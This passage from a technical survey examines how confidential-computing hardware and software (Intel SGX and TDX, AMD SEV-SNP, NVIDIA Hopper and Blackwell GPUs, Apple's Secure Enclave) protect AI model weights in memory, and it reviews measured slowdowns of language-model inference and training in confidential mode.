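These figures apply less well to language models than to the image networks that made up most of the tests. GuardNN and the 2022 version of MGX included BERT, an early language model that doesn't generate text token by token, but none of the studies simulated a growing key-value cache. Image networks also reuse each weight many times, so arithmetic limits the speed of some layers and hides part of the delay from extra memory traffic. In the 2020 study, the slowdown from SGX-style protection rose sharply when the accelerator had only one memory channel. Text generation for one user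 is closer to that case, so it would probably lose more speed from a conventional tree and gain more from removing it.

The training result for MgX is the least reliable. CHaiDNN can't train networks, so Hua and colleagues approximated the backward pass with inference steps and left out the weight update, the step that writes the weights.

Hua and colleagues also built a hardware prototype of GuardNN by adding AES engines to CHaiDNN on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Encryption slowed the four image networks they ran by at most 3.1 per cent, and a fourth AES engine would reduce this to 1.9 per cent. The prototype had no MACs, so they measured only the overhead of confidentiality.

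### Who supplies the version numbers

MGX trusts a confidential environment on the host processor as well as the accelerator, while GuardNN trusts only the accelerator. In GuardNN, the host still schedules the work, but the accelerator has no instruction that outputs weights or results in plaintext, so even a hostile host can't use a command to extract them.

GuardNN keeps the counters for writes on the chip and lets the host supply the version numbers for reading activations. A wrong number makes the data decrypt to noise, but it cannot cause a pad to be reused, because reading encrypts nothing. If an accomplice restored old data and its matching MAC, though, the host could supply the old version number and the read would pass the check. To expose this, GuardNN hashes every instruction and its arguments and signs the hash together with the output. The remote user should then see that the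 host asked for the wrong version, but only after the calculation has finished. The counter for weights stays on the chip, so the host can't bring back an old model this way.

Other designs use the program's structure in a similar way. TNPU (2022), a design for neural-network accelerators, gives each tensor or tile its own version number and also needs no tree over the data. A tensor is a block of numbers that the program treats as one object, such as a layer's weight matrix. TensorTEE (2024) applies tensor-sized protection on both the processor and the accelerator, so data can move between them without changing format.

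*SoftVN* (2022) applies the idea to ordinary processors. Software supplies version numbers for large data structures with simple access patterns, and the usual protection covers the rest of memory. A model running on such a processor would benefit because its weights are large and accessed in a simple pattern.

### LÆGIS: keeping the counters in HBM

When a model is too big for its GPU, part of it has to stay in host memory. For the example model on a single 80 GB H100, that part is at least 60 GB. NVIDIA's software has a feature called unified virtual memory, which moves pages to the GPU when a program needs them and moves others out to make room. In confidential mode, the processor has to encrypt every page before it crosses the PCIe link.

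In *LÆGIS*, Yang and Jog (2026) measured this encryption at about 1.3 GB/s on a server with an H100. Moving 60 GB at that speed would take 46 seconds for every pass through the model. The driver thread that encrypts the pages sat idle for 87 per cent of the run on average, but the processor couldn't use that time to encrypt pages in advance. The message count that Gu and colleagues describe for the PCIe link ties a page's counter to its place in the queue, which is unknown until the GPU requests the page.

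LÆGIS gives each 2 MB block its own counter and stores the counters in a table in HBM, which takes 8 MB per stack. Each counter consists of a 19-bit identifier for the block and a 77-bit number that starts at a random value and increases when the block moves. The processor has a matching table, so it can encrypt pages in any order when it would otherwise be idle. When a page arrives, the GPU looks up the block's counter in its table, checks the MAC and decrypts the page. If an attacker sends an old page, the check fails because the GPU's counter has since increased.

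The table in LÆGIS needs no integrity tree because Yang and Jog assume that nobody can alter HBM. They base this assumption on the packaging and on the lack of published attacks on the HBM of server GPUs, but they don't test it. Toleo makes a similar trade-off with its separate trusted memory, whereas LÆGIS relies on HBM that data-centre GPUs already contain.

The processor's copy of the table is more vulnerable, because Yang and Jog allow it to be stored in memory protected by Intel TDX, which does not check freshness. An attacker who rolled back an entry there could make the processor encrypt a changed page with an old counter. The GPU would reject the page, but both ciphertexts would already have crossed the link, and their XOR would reveal the XOR of the page's old and new contents. Weights are safer than other data here, because encrypting an unchanged page twice with the same counter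 produces the same ciphertext.

To test performance, Yang and Jog added their measurements to GPGPU-Sim, a GPU simulator, and ran 16 programs. With LÆGIS, the programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average as they do in today's confidential mode. With no encryption overhead, they would have run 2.36 times as fast. When the driver fetched more pages in advance, the average speedup from LÆGIS rose to 2.74 times. Speeding up encryption with a simulated AES engine on the processor, but without the new counters, made the programs only 1.19 times as fast, which suggests that the fixed order of the counters slowed them more than slow encryption did.

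The test programs included an image network and an attention calculation like those in language models, but no complete language model. Weights might do better than the tests suggest, because a page of weights never changes, so the processor could in principle encrypt it once and send the same ciphertext many times. LÆGIS instead raises the counter whenever the GPU evicts a block, so it repeats the encryption.

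### Hashing the model on the GPU

Software can also check weights without new memory hardware. Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, propose computing a Merkle tree over the model on the GPU. The program hashes many chunks of the model in parallel and compares the tree's root with the value the model's publisher signed. If a fine-tuned version changes only some chunks, the program can reuse the hashes of the others.

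Hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU takes several minutes, and Spoczynski and Melara claim that a GPU reduces this to seconds. In theory, memory bandwidth limits the hashing speed. If each of two GPUs hashed at its full memory bandwidth of 3 TB/s, checking the example model would take 23 milliseconds, the time needed to read the weights once. Checking every 30 seconds, as in one of Spoczynski and Melara's examples, would then use less than 0.1 per cent of the GPUs' time.

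This method checks the model only at chosen moments, whereas a hardware MAC checks every read. At 23 milliseconds per token, a server could generate about 1,300 tokens between two checks 30 seconds apart. An attacker who altered the weights just after one check and restored them before the next would escape detection. An attacker on the memory bus would also escape detection if they could tell the checks from normal reads and return the correct data only to the checks.

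An intruder who controls the program that reports the result can also make it report a match regardless of the weights. Spoczynski and Melara plan to rely on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a confidential VM to devices such as GPUs. They list hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking as features that depend on it.

Hashing can detect changes made to a model before it reaches memory, which memory protection cannot. A memory controller computes its MACs when the weights arrive, so it will protect a model even if someone has already altered it in storage or replaced it with an older file. A program can detect both by checking the model against the publisher's root hash for the current version.

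## What manufacturers say their chips protect

A manufacturer's statement that its chip lacks a protection is good evidence, because a company gains nothing by disclaiming a protection it has built. Its claims about what the chip does are weaker evidence, because outsiders can rarely inspect the circuits. Neither Intel nor AMD claims that its confidential VMs detect when data in memory has been replaced with an older copy.

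### Intel's move away from the tree

Intel's first SGX engine protected 96 MB of data and worked only in single-processor machines. In 2021 Intel brought SGX to its large server processors as Scalable SGX, which covers up to 512 GB per processor. In the original layout, 512 GB of data would have needed another 128 GB for counters and tags and about 9 GB for the tree. Intel dropped the counters, tags and tree and encrypted memory with AES-XTS instead.

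Scalable SGX relies on access control for the rest of its protection. The processor blocks software outside the enclave, including the hypervisor, from accessing enclave memory. Access control does not affect a board on the memory channel, because the board does not request memory through the processor.

TDX encrypts memory in the same way but gives each confidential VM its own key. It has two modes for detecting changes.

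In logical integrity (LI) mode, the memory controller stores a one-bit ownership tag with each 64-byte line, in the space that memory modules reserve for error correction. The tag records whether the line belongs to a confidential VM. If a hostile hypervisor overwrites a line of weights, the controller clears the tag because the write did not come from a confidential VM. When the VM next reads that line, the controller finds the tag cleared and raises an error, which stops the VM. If the hypervisor tries to read the line, it gets zeros, so it cannot compare ciphertexts over time.

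These checks work only on requests that pass through the controller. Someone with an interposer can change the ciphertext in transit without changing the tag, and the VM will receive meaningless data without warning.

Cryptographic integrity (CI) mode adds a 28-bit MAC, which the controller computes from the encrypted line, its address and the ownership tag. The MAC also goes into the error-correction space, so it adds no memory traffic. The controller uses the MAC to detect altered and spliced lines, and each failed check stops the VM until the owner restarts it.

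Neither mode detects replay, because the MAC does not cover a counter.

When researchers published interposer attacks in 2025, Intel acknowledged that AES-XTS offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against people with physical access. It therefore declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities.

### AMD's table of page owners

AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory with an address-based tweak and no counter. In earlier versions of SEV, a hypervisor could overwrite a VM's encrypted pages, swap them or put old ones back. SNP prevents this with a reverse map table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory. Each entry records which VM owns the page and the address where that VM expects to find it. The processor checks the entry before allowing a write, and stops a VM from using a page that the hypervisor has moved.

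For a server with 2 TB of memory, the table takes about 8 GB. It contains no information about the pages' contents, so the processor cannot use it to detect a change that someone makes in the memory module. AMD nevertheless describes SNP as integrity protection, and Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend it for GPU servers as a defence against "memory integrity attacks". A customer could easily take this to include physical tampering. AMD's published threat model covers someone who removes the modules and reads them later but excludes someone who alters DRAM while the VM is running.

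SNP at first blocked the hypervisor from writing to a VM's private memory but not from reading it. A hypervisor could therefore use the ciphertext to detect when a value at one address repeated, without special hardware. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors added ciphertext hiding, which returns a fixed value when the hypervisor reads this memory. The attestation report shows whether ciphertext hiding is on. The feature hides the ciphertext only from software, so an interposer can still capture it.

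### NVIDIA's protected region

NVIDIA's design grew out of copy protection for films. Its GPUs could set aside a region of memory for decoded video frames, which the GPU could send to a screen but not copy elsewhere. NVIDIA's engineers first adapted this for the Ampere generation, in a trial version that kept data confidential but did not protect code or detect changes to data or code. The H100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with all of these protections.

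The H100 divides its HBM into a protected and an unprotected region. When it starts in confidential mode, firewalls on PCIe and NVLink block outside access to the protected region, which holds the weights and the program in plaintext. A compute engine that uses protected memory cannot write outside that region. The copy engines can, but their hardware encrypts whatever they send out with AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with a MAC.

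A copy engine decrypts the weights from the bounce buffer into the protected region. They stay unencrypted there, and access control protects them, much as it keeps other software out of an SGX enclave.

The GPU must also clear one customer's weights from memory before the next customer uses it. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it. Confidential mode also turns off the debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the baseboard management controller to basic information about the card's health.

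A 96-bit message count on the PCIe link must never repeat under one key, so the software should replace keys from time to time. NVIDIA (2025) lists the lack of key replacement as a known issue in the eight-GPU Hopper mode. If a count runs out, transfers fail, and the owner has to restart the VM to get new keys. Blackwell also lacked key replacement in that release. The limit should matter little to a server that loads its weights once, but more to one that constantly moves pages between the CPU and the GPU.

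### Which physical attacks are in scope

Nertney and Mandakolathur divide physical attacks into "basic" ones, which NVIDIA's confidential mode should resist, and "sophisticated" ones, which are out of scope. They do not define the boundary, but they list as a goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code", so NVIDIA's classification treats interposers as basic tools.

NVIDIA can meet this goal on PCIe, where it controls the encryption at both ends. For the VM's data in DDR memory, it relies on the CPU manufacturer's protection, and Intel and AMD both put interposers out of scope. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper would expect a guarantee that neither Intel nor AMD gives.

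The same caution applies to claims of replay protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "data rollback and replay attacks" as in scope, but the defence they describe is the message count on the link, which does not protect data stored in the VM's memory.

NVIDIA has also narrowed its claims about protecting the links between GPUs. In 2023, Nertney gave PCIe and NVLink as examples of connections an attacker could tap, and wrote that the GPU must encrypt every request that enters or leaves it. The 2025 edition repeats this rule but omits NVLink from the examples, and elsewhere it says that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted. According to a summary of NVIDIA's announcement of the eight-GPU mode, the traffic is left unencrypted to improve performance.

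Blackwell restores this protection with encryption circuits in NVLink. They work at nearly the full speed of the link, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The software was ready later than the hardware, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still limited each confidential VM on its B200 to one GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, servers with the B200 or the newer B300 now support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

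### Why HBM stays in plaintext

NVIDIA says it leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because memory inside the package is "considered secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers". Leaving it unencrypted also lets the GPU read model weights at full memory bandwidth in confidential mode.

This argument is reasonable for a technician with an interposer, but not for a laboratory that opens the package. Timing may also have played a part. NVIDIA's confidential-computing team asked for its features late in the H100's hardware development, and adding an encryption engine to the memory path would have been a much larger change than adding a firewall.

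Published studies disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM, but NVIDIA's own documents suggest that they do not. NVIDIA's release notes announce memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but do not mention it for the B200, which uses HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", which could suggest otherwise, but this is poor evidence because Nertney used almost the same sentence in 2023 about the H100, whose HBM is in plaintext.

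The documents on newer accelerators do not settle the matter either:

- **NVIDIA Vera Rubin.** NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported platforms, and NVIDIA says that confidential computing covers the whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the system "encrypts every bus". None of them mentions the contents of HBM. The connection between the GPU and its HBM could count as a bus, but NVIDIA would probably advertise HBM encryption if Rubin had it, as it did with external memory on the RTX PRO 6000.
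- **AMD Instinct MI455X.** The white paper on this GPU from AMD describes a trusted execution environment and optional AES-GCM encryption on the links between GPUs. Its chapter on memory covers the 432 GB of HBM without mentioning encryption. A brochure from AMD for Helios, the rack that contains these GPUs, does list "memory encryption" but does not specify which memory. It may mean the DRAM of the rack's EPYC processors, which AMD already encrypts.

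An owner of weights would need a written answer from the manufacturer before relying on encrypted HBM in either product.

### What researchers found on the link to the GPU

NVIDIA publishes the source code of some of its drivers, but not of the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. So Gu and colleagues tried to check the design from outside. They used a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential VM. They added logging to the open drivers and replaced libraries that the closed programs call with modified versions, then compared what they observed with NVIDIA's patents.

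The researchers found that the VM and the GPU derive 44 keys from one shared secret. Eight copy engines use 32 of these keys. Each engine has four, because it uses separate keys for each direction of data transfer and for ordinary programs and drivers. They then traced six paths that data takes across the untrusted link.

| Path | What a hostile host can still see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Queue metadata is readable and open to changes |
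| The driver's own memory transfers | Timing gives a rough idea of their size |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when one occurs |
| Moving pages between CPU and GPU memory | Some queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected |
| Wiping freed GPU memory | Commands are readable, and completion signals are unprotected |
| CUDA programs and their data, including weights | Unknown |

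The first finding is that the host can read metadata in the queue through which the driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor. The queue lies in shared memory, and the driver encrypts each command and its arguments but leaves the metadata in plaintext, including sequence numbers, message sizes and the pointers that mark the next command to write or read.

Gu and colleagues also show how an attacker could find the queue among many gigabytes of memory. The driver keeps a table of the queue's addresses, and the first entry holds the table's own address. An attacker can therefore scan memory for a value that matches the address where it is stored, then use the table to find the queue.

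The host can watch the pointers to learn when the driver issues commands and when the GPU finishes them. It might also be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers. Gu and colleagues read the metadata from real memory, but they describe this manipulation only as a possibility and do not report an attack that used it. The metadata contains no weights, so the leak would be more useful for studying or disrupting a server's activity than for stealing a model.

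The timing leak is even smaller. In 4,394 transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer.

The study could not inspect the most important path for weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's closed driver collect keys for the copy engines, and they infer that it uses them to encrypt weights and program code. This is very likely, but they did not observe the encryption itself. An owner therefore still depends largely on NVIDIA's word that weights are protected in transit. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the metadata too.

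### Apple's small protected memory

Apple has sold devices with replay protection for years. Its phones and computers contain a Secure Enclave, a separate processor on the main chip that handles passcodes, fingerprints and encryption keys. The enclave uses a reserved part of the device's ordinary DRAM, and the enclave's memory protection engine encrypts that part with a new random key each time the device starts.

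The engine encrypts each block with AES-XEX, a close relative of AES-XTS, and stores a MAC beside it. Since the A11 chip of 2017, it has also stored an anti-replay value for each block, which changes on every write and is included in the MAC's input. An integrity tree protects these values. The tree's root is stored in memory inside the enclave, and the engine updates the tree up to the root on every write. If a check fails, the enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts.

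In Apple's description, the anti-replay value is an input to the MAC but not to the encryption. If so, someone watching the DRAM could still compare ciphertexts, as with AES-XTS, but could not restore an old one without being detected.

Apple does not publish the size of the protected region. The enclave runs only a small operating system and a few services, so the region is probably megabytes in size, thousands of times smaller than the 140 GB example model. Apple's design shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with an integrity tree in very large numbers. It is weak evidence for the overhead of a tree covering a server's memory, because a region this small needs few tree levels and the enclave's workload is light.

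### Protections by product

In this table, "not stated" means that the manufacturer's documents leave the point open.

| Product and memory | Encryption | MAC | Freshness | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's first SGX, 96 MB of DRAM | Counter mode | 56 bits | Yes, by integrity tree | Tampering with DRAM in scope |
| Intel Scalable SGX, DRAM | AES-XTS | None in the basic version | No | Interposers out of scope |
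| Intel TDX in LI mode, DRAM | AES-XTS | None, only an ownership tag | No | Interposers out of scope |
| Intel TDX in CI mode, DRAM | AES-XTS | 28 bits | No | Interposers out of scope |
| AMD SEV-SNP, DRAM | AES with an address tweak | None | No | Reading removed modules in scope, interposers out |
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell, PCIe transfers | AES-GCM | Yes | Yes, by message count | Interposers and bus analysers in scope |
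| NVIDIA H100, HBM | None | None | No | Opening the package out of scope |
| NVIDIA B200, HBM | Not stated, probably none | Not stated | Not stated | Opening the package out of scope |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, external DRAM | Yes, mode not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Basic attacks in scope |
| NVIDIA Rubin and AMD MI455X, HBM | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apple Secure Enclave, small region of DRAM | AES-XEX | Yes | Yes, by integrity tree | Tampering with DRAM in scope |

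## Measured slowdowns when models run on shipped hardware

In published measurements, a language model running in confidential mode can lose only 1 to 3 per cent of its speed if it fits in its GPU's memory, but more than 80 per cent if some of its weights are kept in the server's main memory. Those weights have to cross an encrypted link to the GPU repeatedly, and how often each program used that link explains most of the difference.

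Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are losses in throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second. The baseline for GPUs is the same type of GPU in an ordinary virtual machine with confidential mode off.

### Language models on processors

For *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran Meta's open model Llama2 entirely on Intel processors. They tested a 32-core Xeon Gold 6530 with 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers, measuring throughput in batches of six requests and delay per token with one request at a time. Compared with a bare machine, SGX added 4.8 to 6.2 per cent overhead and TDX added 5.5 to 10.7 per cent. An ordinary virtual machine added 1.8 to 5.4 per cent, and TDX added 3.0 to 7.0 per cent relative to that virtual machine.

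The overhead fell with larger batches because the processor then decrypts fewer bytes per token. On a 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580, with weights compressed to 8 bits, TDX's overhead dropped from 9–11 per cent at small batches to 6 per cent or less at a batch of 64. Chrapek and colleagues also timed the parts of each layer and found the longest delays in the steps that move the most data, which points to memory encryption as a major cause.

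Models slowed down more when spread over two processors, and TDX's overhead rose to 12–24 per cent. The processors encrypt everything they send each other, and TDX also did not follow instructions to keep data in the memory nearest the cores that use it. SGX placed data even less well, with overheads of up to 230 per cent. Llama2 70B, the same size as the 140 GB example model, took more than 200 milliseconds per token on two of the smaller processors, which is slower than a person reads. Better drivers could reduce this overhead without changing the encryption.

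There appear to be no published measurements of a language model running on an AMD processor under SEV-SNP. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks of other programs in which AMD's and Intel's overheads were close, so a language model would likely slow down by a similar amount on both.

### Inference on GPUs

The first GPU results showed small slowdowns. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues reported overheads below 7 per cent for most requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Chrapek and colleagues then measured performance losses of 4.4 to 7.5 per cent for Llama2 7B on a rented H100 with an AMD host processor.

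*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on an H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0 per cent for Mistral-7B and 17.5 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The paper gives these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the difference by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. The first token also took 22 and 28 per cent longer to arrive. The larger model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode, so a test under light load would overestimate how many users the server can handle. The study did not profile the hardware, so the difference from the earlier H100 results remains unexplained.

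Two studies cover Blackwell GPUs in detail. Yin and Wang tested the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000 in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). Asad and Grunseid tested the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), running each workload on one server with confidential mode on and off. Both pairs are independent of NVIDIA, but they work for Phala and Confidential.ai, which have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

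| Measured by | GPU | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues (Mozilla) | H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues (Mozilla) | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests a second | 1.1% |
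| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-31B, 128 requests at once | 14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 16–64 requests at once | 1.7–2.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| NVIDIA (vendor's figures) | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

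NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to its best case. The median loss across its 14 tests was 3.5%. NVIDIA used serving software with recent changes for confidential mode and ran the baseline without symmetric memory, an option that might have made normal mode faster. It lists time to first token among its measurements but does not publish the results. Its figures are still plausible because they fall within the range that Asad and Grunseid measured for well-tuned servers.

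### Where the time goes

Computation inside the GPU slows very little. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. Their test of HBM itself reached only 91 per cent, and they do not explain the shortfall. Large multiplications depend more on arithmetic than on memory, so the first result does not rule out a loss of HBM bandwidth. But Asad and Grunseid found no slowdown when eight B200s served one request at a time, a workload that depends heavily on reading weights from HBM, so any such loss is probably small.

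The link between the CPU and the GPU is much slower in confidential mode. On the B300, copying data to the GPU slowed from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop from 55.3 to 5.8 GB/s on an H100. The CPU encrypts data for the bounce buffer in software, and a program normally uses only about one core at a time for this. When Asad and Grunseid increased the number of threads to 16, the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang reached a combined 34 GB/s by running several processes, each with its own session on the GPU.

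Very little data crosses this link when a model stays in HBM. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* assumes an encrypted link of 4 GB/s, at which an H100 must perform about 250,000 arithmetic operations per byte received to stay busy. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 4 billion operations per byte when it reads a 1,000-token prompt, because the prompt is only about 4 KB.

The 34–39 per cent losses in the table therefore come from fixed delays, not from limited bandwidth. The CPU launches kernels on the GPU, small programs that each carry out one step such as a matrix multiplication, and in confidential mode it has to encrypt every launch command. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per launch in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. They then simulated generating a token with 181 launches, which took 2.6 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.4 in confidential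 mode. The launches account for about 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds, so other delays must have contributed.

Serving programs can avoid most launches with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the CPU starts with a single command. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step this way, confidential mode made it only 4 per cent slower.

The other fixed delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving programs normally keep the GPU busy by preparing the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode they have to wait for the copy to finish. With Qwen3-8B and 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent in normal mode. Nemotron lost only about 2 per cent because its design prevents this overlap even in normal mode.

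These delays last about as long on a faster GPU, so they take up a larger share of the running time. In one test by Yin and Wang, the same serving program lost about 10 per cent of its performance on the RTX PRO 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300.

### Loading once and paging repeatedly

Confidential mode's slower transfers matter much less if the weights stay on the GPU after loading. At the B300 bandwidths, loading the 140 GB example model takes at least 2.5 seconds in normal mode and 12.4 seconds in confidential mode. If the server then runs for a day without reloading the weights, the extra 9.9 seconds are about 0.01 per cent of its time.

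Suppose instead that other models fill most of the GPU's memory, so the server must load a tenth of the weights (14 GB) for every request.

| Transfer | Normal mode, 55.48 GB/s | Confidential mode, 11.26 GB/s | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GB, once | 2.5 seconds | 12.4 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
| 14 GB, for one request | 0.25 seconds | 1.24 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 14 GB, for each of 10,000 requests | 42 minutes | 3 hours 27 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes |

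After ten requests, paging has added as much time as loading the whole model did. A request with two seconds of computation would take 3.2 seconds instead of 2.3. If the GPU could hold the 14 GB only while using them, the server would have to fetch them again for every token, and a 200-token answer would take over three minutes longer. NVIDIA's automatic paging between CPU and GPU memory is slower still. Yang and Jog measured its encryption at 1.3 GB/s, and at that rate each 14 GB transfer would take almost 11 seconds.

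Tan and colleagues measured this kind of slowdown by running OPT-66B, a 132 GB model, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Throughput fell by 83 to 88 per cent in confidential mode. The link's lower bandwidth explains nearly all of this loss, since it would have reduced throughput by 89 per cent if the link had been the only limit.

Even a model that fits in GPU memory can need paging when many users fill the key-value cache. A server running OPT-30B, whose weights take 60 GB, had to move parts of the cache to main memory and back, and performance fell by 33 to 53 per cent. Yin and Wang restored 1.1 GB of cache per request on a B300, and the time to the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

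### Software that avoids the delays

#### Encrypting ahead of time

PipeLLM, built by Tan and colleagues, encrypts weights before the GPU requests them. The encryption depends on the link's message count, so PipeLLM has to predict both which data the GPU will need and what the count will be when that data is sent. The data is fairly easy to predict because serving programs use a model's layers in a fixed order and reload parts of the cache by simple rules.

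PipeLLM keeps the encrypted data in the virtual machine's private memory until the GPU requests it. If the count has not yet reached the predicted value, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy messages to advance it. If the count has passed that value, it discards the encrypted copy and encrypts the data again. PipeLLM also uses several CPU threads, which the standard software does not.

With PipeLLM, the loss for models too large for the GPU fell from as much as 88 per cent to less than 20 per cent. The loss from moving the key-value cache of OPT-30B fell from 33–53 per cent to 5–14 per cent. Most of the remaining loss came from the link, which reached only about 40 GB/s even when encryption did not delay transfers. In a test where PipeLLM predicted the order wrongly every time, performance fell by only 8.3 per cent, because it could still use most of the data it had prepared. The dummy messages reveal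 to someone watching the link that the server is paging.

Tan and colleagues chose not to resend the ciphertext of unchanged weights, because doing so would require the GPU to accept a message it had already received, which could expose the link to replay attacks.

#### Changing the serving programs

The 2026 changes mainly target the fixed delays. In SGLang, a serving program, developers moved the copying of new tokens to a separate thread so that the main program no longer waits for it. NVIDIA lists this change along with wider use of CUDA graphs and a new timer for choosing the fastest kernels. The new timer is needed because the usual one gives unreliable results in confidential mode.

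Asad and Grunseid tested these changes with Qwen2.5-72B on one B200. Losses were within 1 per cent for up to 32 simultaneous requests, though they reached 6.5 per cent for one combination of long prompts and long answers. These figures can't be compared directly with the 39 per cent that Qwen3-8B lost on the unmodified program, because a 72-billion-parameter model takes longer over each token, so the same fixed delay slows it proportionally less. Better evidence for the changes comes from one single-GPU test, in which the separate thread cut the time per token from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, matching normal mode.

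Yin and Wang turned off the overlap in vLLM, another serving program, with a single command-line option. This raised the confidential throughput of Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode. Most of the remaining difference came from working without overlap, which also slows the server in normal mode. They then restored the overlap with a separate thread, and at 512 simultaneous requests throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. They say in their abstract that this recovered up to 92 per cent of the gap, but it brought the server to 92 per cent of normal speed and closed about half the gap.

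vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load the 63 GB GPT-OSS-120B model onto a B300 in confidential mode. At 11.3 GB/s, the transfer alone would take under six seconds. Yin and Wang cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds by copying parts of the model through eight GPU sessions opened in advance. They call the difference a 34-fold slowdown, but they did not time the default loader in normal mode, so the loader itself probably causes some of the slowdown.

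### Several GPUs and training

When a model runs on several GPUs, they exchange data over NVLink, which Blackwell encrypts in hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 11 to 18 per cent and increased the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The slowdown depends on how much of its time the model spends on these exchanges.

The test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. Tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among the GPUs, requires them to combine their results at every layer. These exchanges are much larger when the model reads a prompt than when it writes a token, so the slowdown was greater for short answers, where reading the prompt is a larger share of the work. It was 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens but only about 3 per cent for answers of 2,048. With four GPUs instead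 of eight, the slowdown for the longer answers fell to 1.5 per cent, and the server produced 94 per cent as many tokens as it did with eight. An owner who cares about speed should therefore use no more GPUs per copy of the model than the model needs.

Training exchanges more data because the GPUs combine their gradients at every step. On eight B200s, a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 13.95 seconds in normal mode and 15.8 seconds in confidential mode, an increase of 13 per cent. With 8-bit arithmetic, confidential mode made the step 24 per cent longer, because the faster arithmetic does not speed up encryption. For a mixture-of-experts model, the increase was 11 per cent.

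In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) report far larger slowdowns. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards. Each GPU held a full copy of the model and passed its gradients around a ring, which takes six rounds with four GPUs. In every round, each GPU must encrypt and authenticate what it sends, then check and decrypt what it receives.

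Training programs normally split gradients into many small exchanges so they can start sending before the calculation ends. Here, the many exchanges multiplied the fixed overhead. When Lee and colleagues sent the gradients in larger pieces, the slowdown fell to about threefold. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink avoids most of the remaining slowdown. In the same kind of exchange, Asad and Grunseid measured a drop from 185 to 156 GB/s, or 16 per cent, although their table gives 10 per cent.

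Models that span several servers are likely to slow down more. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for this route on H100s, compared with 40 GB/s normally, but neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured a model running this way.

### Encryption without freshness

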